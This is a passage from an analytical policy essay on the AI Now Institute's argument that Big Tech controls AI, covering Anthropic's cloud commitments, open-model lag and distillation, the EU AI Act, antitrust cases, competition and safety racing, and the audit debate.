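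The guaranteed minimums for the three big clouds make up 31 percent of the total. Some of the rest may still reach them, but much of it goes to other suppliers, including SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI and so competes with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

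Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments if demand fell. Kahn compares the original filing's minimum of $475 billion in cloud commitments with about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales. AI Now predicted this kind of dependence, though it is also an ordinary risk for a company that has bet on growth.

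The suppliers also have financial claims on Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent. But their funding has not given them votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust elects most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Because the suppliers do not formally control Anthropic, the case for classing it as part of Big Tech has to rest on what it pays them and the funding they provide.

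How much a developer depends on a supplier is a matter of how easily it could replace that supplier. AI Now's claim would be weak if Anthropic could lose Google or Amazon and replace the capacity within months at a similar price. The contracts don't show whether it could. Having several suppliers helps, but when chips are scarce, the others may all lack the capacity to take on a customer this large.

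### From "no moat" to DeepSeek

Downloadable models offer another way to compete with Big Tech, since their users don't pay for the original training. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors. After the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, volunteers had quickly learned to customise it using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The engineer wrote that outsiders were doing things for $100 that Google struggled to do for $10 million. The memo was one employee's opinion, and the volunteers' low costs depended on Meta having paid for the original training.

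*Open (For Business)* (2023), by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, makes the fullest case that openness leaves Big Tech's power intact. It argues that even when models are very open, large companies still control the computing power, the data and much of the essential software. Meta and Google, for example, created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building models. Outside developers who improve an open model may be doing unpaid work for the company that released it.

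The reply defending AI Now's claim about dependence has been proved right about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. The reply's point about compute is true but weaker support for the claim, because someone who has downloaded a model can run it on any suitable machine, including their own or a smaller cloud company's, and can move it later. If most use of open models turned out to take place outside the three big clouds, the defence would fail. The AI Now Institute anticipates this objection by arguing that smaller clouds are not independent either, since CoreWeave relied almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft. But Microsoft also depended on CoreWeave, renting capacity from it because it was short of its own.

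DeepSeek revived debate over the argument in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day, while Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's rose.

AI Now replied that cheaper AI would increase total demand for cloud services. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The effect depends on how much demand grows when prices fall. If the cost of an answer halves, spending on computing rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers. Anthropic's commitments suggest that demand has grown fast enough to raise spending so far, although they are partly based on expected future demand.

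Greater demand doesn't by itself help Big Tech, which could lose share in a growing market. AI Now also argued that the cloud companies win whether compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, or becomes plentiful, because their costs fall. Since they win in both cases, the supply of compute can't test the argument. Evidence against it would be a lasting fall in the big clouds' AI revenue as models got cheaper, or a steady shift of spending to other suppliers, even if total demand kept rising.

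### How far behind open models are

Followers can keep up partly through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This gives them some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The AI Now Institute wrote that R1 itself was widely believed to have relied heavily on OpenAI's work, but this is less clear.

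If DeepSeek did copy a leading model through distillation, that gives some support to both sides of the argument. Distillation weakens the leaders' advantage, because rivals can acquire in months what cost billions to develop. But a company that relies on it needs a leader to learn from, and the leader can try to detect and block it. Distillation is therefore better evidence that leads are short than that a company could reach the frontier alone on a small budget.

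Raschka measures these leads by counting the days between each major open-weight release and the release of the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 |

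By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. The figures don't show open models steadily closing the gap or falling further behind. They also exclude models that the laboratories have built but not released. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap users experience on unfamiliar work.

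Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reported in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index and cost 60 percent as much. The four highest-scoring models were closed, and the next four were open. Mozilla found that both kinds were adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but closed models were about four months ahead on longer tasks.

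AI Now's remaining reply is that once models are cheap and similar, the advantage passes to whoever controls distribution. Microsoft can put an assistant into its office software, Google into search, and Apple into its phones. This would explain why investors bought shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple on the day they sold Nvidia. It fits the sales figures less well. ChatGPT gained its users without an operating system or search engine to promote it, and about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. But some of those businesses buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so the incumbents may be distributing more of it than that figure suggests. The reply would be hard to defend if independent developers kept winning customers through their own sites and apps while the incumbents' built-in assistants offered models just as good.

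## AI Now's policy proposals and what governments did

The AI Now Institute published its argument with a list of demands, mainly for US lawmakers and regulators but also for the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act. Most of the demands address a particular part of the argument.

| Proposal | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| No exemption for general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act | Big Tech companies build or fund most of the models |
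| Documentation of data and design choices | Developers keep these secret even when they call a release "open" |
| Responsibility shared by developers and the companies that deploy their models | Developers earn money from customers who can't inspect the model |
| Use of existing law | Companies extend their head start while lawmakers debate new rules |
| Competition enforcement against dependence on a few suppliers | Start-ups rely on Big Tech's clouds |
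| Limits on data collection | Big Tech's records of people's behaviour |
| Tougher merger review | Big Tech buys data and potential competitors |
| Audits not to be the main remedy | Audits leave a company's size and business model unchanged |

### Duties for developers in the EU

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal attached duties to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These duties did not apply to developers whose models had no set purpose. In late 2022 the Council, which represents EU governments, proposed some duties for these developers, but would have let them avoid responsibility by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions.

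In April 2023 Kak, Myers West and more than fifty other experts objected to this escape clause in *Five Considerations to Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). They compared it to online privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. They argued that a model can reproduce private information or biased views whatever a customer uses it for, and that customers usually can't examine the training data. They wanted the law to cover image and speech models as well as chatbots, at every stage from data collection to use.

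Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, preferred regulating the uses of AI models to regulating their developers. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, he wrote that good design "doesn't guarantee safety and fairness in its many potential uses". He was right that no duty on a developer can decide whether an employer should let a chatbot reject applicants. But the employer can't correct faults in training data it has never seen, so Engler's point is a reason to regulate uses as well as developers. AI Now wanted duties for both developers and the organizations that use their models. The US government reportedly argued in a leaked paper that duties on developers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. That objection is stronger against requiring developers to foresee every use than against requiring them to document their own work.

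The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 imposes duties on both groups. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

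Providers can still use a weaker form of the disclaimer, but it doesn't remove their basic duties for the model. A customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out such a change.

AI Now got much of what it wanted, but it may not have been the cause, since the Council had backed duties for these developers before the experts published their brief. The duties also don't make Big Tech easier to challenge, because a start-up that trains a model of the same size has the same duties as Google.

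The industry associations that opposed such duties in the name of open source gave the example of a lone developer who publishes a document-reading tool and becomes responsible for uses that nobody could predict. AI Now called this a caricature, but the final Act addresses the concern by exempting providers of freely licensed models with public parameters from supplying the technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but these requirements leave the lone developer with little to fear. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a large company that gives away a leading model still has the full set of duties.

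Compliance costs might also protect incumbents. A legal and testing team costing $10 million a year would add 1 percent to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion and 50 percent to the costs of one spending $20 million. Something similar happened after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 percent.

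The AI Now Institute's *2023 Landscape Report* describes a related case, Google's plan to remove the cookies that let other companies track people across websites. Publishers complained that this would strengthen Google, which had its own data. AI Now proposed also limiting the data that companies collect through their own products. The AI Act's compute threshold addresses compliance costs by reserving the heaviest duties for developers that already spend a great deal on training. That protects small companies fairly well, although a newcomer must pay for compliance just when it starts to compete with the leaders.

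The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. For now, the EU has reversed its 2021 position, because model developers have duties and most providers of high-risk systems do not yet have them.

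### Splitting up the compute business

In their September 2023 primer, Vipra and Myers West listed seven antitrust options for the compute market. Three would separate businesses that the largest companies now combine:

- **Cloud services and chip design.** A cloud provider that designs its own chips can tie customers to them.
- **Chips and the software that runs on them.** Developers know Nvidia's CUDA software well and have no good alternative, which makes it hard to leave Nvidia. Regulators could instead require it to work with other companies' chips.
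- **Cloud services and AI models.** A provider without its own model has no reason to favour that model over a customer's.

The fourth option was to treat compute providers as common carriers, which must serve all customers on equal terms, as railways traditionally did. The rest were early action against mergers, enforcement against practices such as bundling, and fair-treatment rules for marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to other companies' models.

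Vipra and Myers West also proposed barring companies from training models on data that consumers gave them for another purpose, and banning noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. The FTC adopted a noncompete ban in April 2024, but a Texas court struck it down that August and the agency later dropped its appeal. The ruling mattered less for AI than for other industries, because these agreements were already unenforceable in California, where most of the leading US developers are based.

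Others besides AI Now wanted structural change. A December 2023 letter published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2023) also raised structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and public alternatives.

AI Now's *A Roadmap for Action* (2025) went further. It would make Big Tech companies sell their cloud businesses, bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models and stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. These measures would weaken the incumbents and reduce dependence on them, but they could increase concentration. Google is one of the few companies with models near the frontier, and if it closed its model business instead of selling it, customers would have one fewer supplier. The roadmap also suggests a ban on partnerships between the big cloud companies and competitive start-ups. Such a ban in 2019 would have denied OpenAI the money and computers it used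 to overtake Google.

In their paper, Vipra and Korinek accept that one company may be the cheapest supplier of the most capable models. They propose regulating those models somewhat like a public utility, with standards for safety, privacy, reliability and equal treatment. They would also have antitrust agencies stop the company from extending its monopoly into the products built on its model. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* recommends utility-style regulation for the cloud itself.

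Separation removes a company's motive to favour its own products, so regulators have less conduct to police. Utility regulation keeps the savings from scale and integration, but needs a regulator that understands the company's costs and can resist its lobbying. The two can be combined, since a separated cloud company could still be required to treat its customers equally. Separating cloud companies from model developers doesn't require anyone to train the same model twice, but splitting one model developer into several would be harder to justify if Vipra and Korinek are right about costs.

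### What competition authorities did

AI Now asked Congress to pass "the full package of antitrust bills from the 117th Congress", which had ended three months earlier. One bill would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, another would have let regulators break up conflicting businesses, and a third would have made the platforms prove that their acquisitions were harmless. None of the three became law. Senators reintroduced the first in June 2023, but it failed again.

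Merger policy moved closer to AI Now's position. In December 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued new guidelines, under which a merger may be illegal if it entrenches or extends a dominant position. The agencies had announced the revision in January 2022, more than a year before AI Now's report. Kak and Myers West were advising the FTC at the time, though that doesn't show they influenced the guidelines. The FTC kept the guidelines after the change of administration in 2025, but they don't bind courts and help little with deals the agencies never see. The AI Now Institute complains that Nvidia's purchases of the start-ups Deci AI and OctoAI were too small to require notification.

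The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tested whether merger law covers partnerships. The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the business is large enough in the UK.

| Deal | CMA decision |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but no serious threat to competition |
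| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: Anthropic's UK business too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: material influence, but no change to full control |

Four of the five cases ended before the CMA assessed harm to competition. This supports AI Now's complaint that merger rules miss indirect forms of dependence. But in the OpenAI case, the CMA found that Microsoft had influence over the company without controlling it, which counts against AI Now's habit of treating OpenAI as part of Microsoft.

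The most important US ruling came from a case about search. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Justice Department asked him to make Google give up its stakes in AI companies, a remedy AI Now praised, but later dropped the request. On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser. He barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini assistant, but still allowed Google to pay for default placement. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

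The ban on exclusive deals should help independent developers reach customers. The order to share data targets an advantage that AI Now also wanted to reduce, but AI Now preferred to stop the data collection, warning that making a dominant company share its data spreads surveillance to more companies. Mehta also cited new competition from chatbots as a reason for restraint, so OpenAI's success, which AI Now had counted as evidence of Big Tech's power, helped Google keep its browser.

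Action on cloud markets has been slower. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in the UK cloud market was not working well and recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November the European Commission began examining whether their cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for dominant platforms. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to let customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. These rules help ordinary businesses more than large AI developers that have committed to years of purchases.

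### Competition and safety

Supporters of more competition in AI must address the concern that rivals will race each other and neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can improve their chances of building powerful AI first by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. On this view, a market with few developers may be safer, because a company with a secure lead can delay a release without being overtaken.

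Vipra and Myers West argue that concentration itself causes racing, because cloud companies protect their positions by releasing products before they are ready. Their argument shows that a few large companies can race as hard as many small ones, but not that more competitors would make them slow down. A monopolist would have no one to race, but its mistakes would affect every customer at once, and none of them could switch to a more careful supplier.

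The objection applies more to some of AI Now's proposals than to others. Equal access to compute would probably bring in more developers and could intensify a race, while removing cloud companies from the model market would reduce the number of competitors. Safety duties that apply to every leading developer help however many companies compete, because each gains less by skipping precautions. Without such duties, even a leading company can decide for itself when to take precautions. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

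### The dispute over audits

In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued against making audits the main response to harmful AI. It wrote that auditors had no agreed standards, so companies could steer them towards the least threatening questions and treat audits as a cost of doing business. It preferred bans on some uses, and inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company broke a specific rule. It also claimed that audits risk entrenching the industry's power, citing the fact that Microsoft, Google and others promoted their own auditing tools. This suggests that companies prefer audits to bans, but not that audits make those companies harder to compete with.

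Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, wanted to reform audits, with clear standards, published findings and possibly accreditation for auditors.

Governments have since made outside auditors a larger part of AI policy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which made voluntary commitments to the White House, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

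AI Now would probably call these second-party audits, because the companies hire the auditors. It reserves the term "third-party" for audits by journalists, researchers and others with no contract with the company. The White House timetable also illustrates AI Now's complaint about standards, since the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. The Illinois law has the advantage of being compulsory, but how much its audits achieve will depend on whether auditors judge the safety of a company's practices or only confirm that it followed its own plan.

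AI Now's 2025 roadmap would still require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and would make companies give auditors the information they need. It proposes these requirements alongside bans and structural separation.

### From lawmakers to organisers

By 2025 AI Now had less faith in governments. Its roadmap acknowledges that competition authorities had opened many inquiries but few had led to enforcement or new laws. Kak said in an interview that policy would fail unless people built power from below.

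The roadmap therefore gives much of its space to unions and local campaigns. Hollywood writers won some contractual protection against generative AI after their 2023 strike. Nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how ill patients were. Campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in data-centre construction. AI Now continued this work with *The Data Center Storm* (Finn, 2026), a presentation on community resistance that describes AI as a "hyper consolidation of Big Tech power".

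Workplace agreements can limit what an employer does with AI, but they don't change who owns the models or the chips. Opposition to data centres directly affects the supply of compute. It could slow the expansion of both Big Tech and smaller cloud companies, and a shortage of new data centres would increase the value of those that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own.
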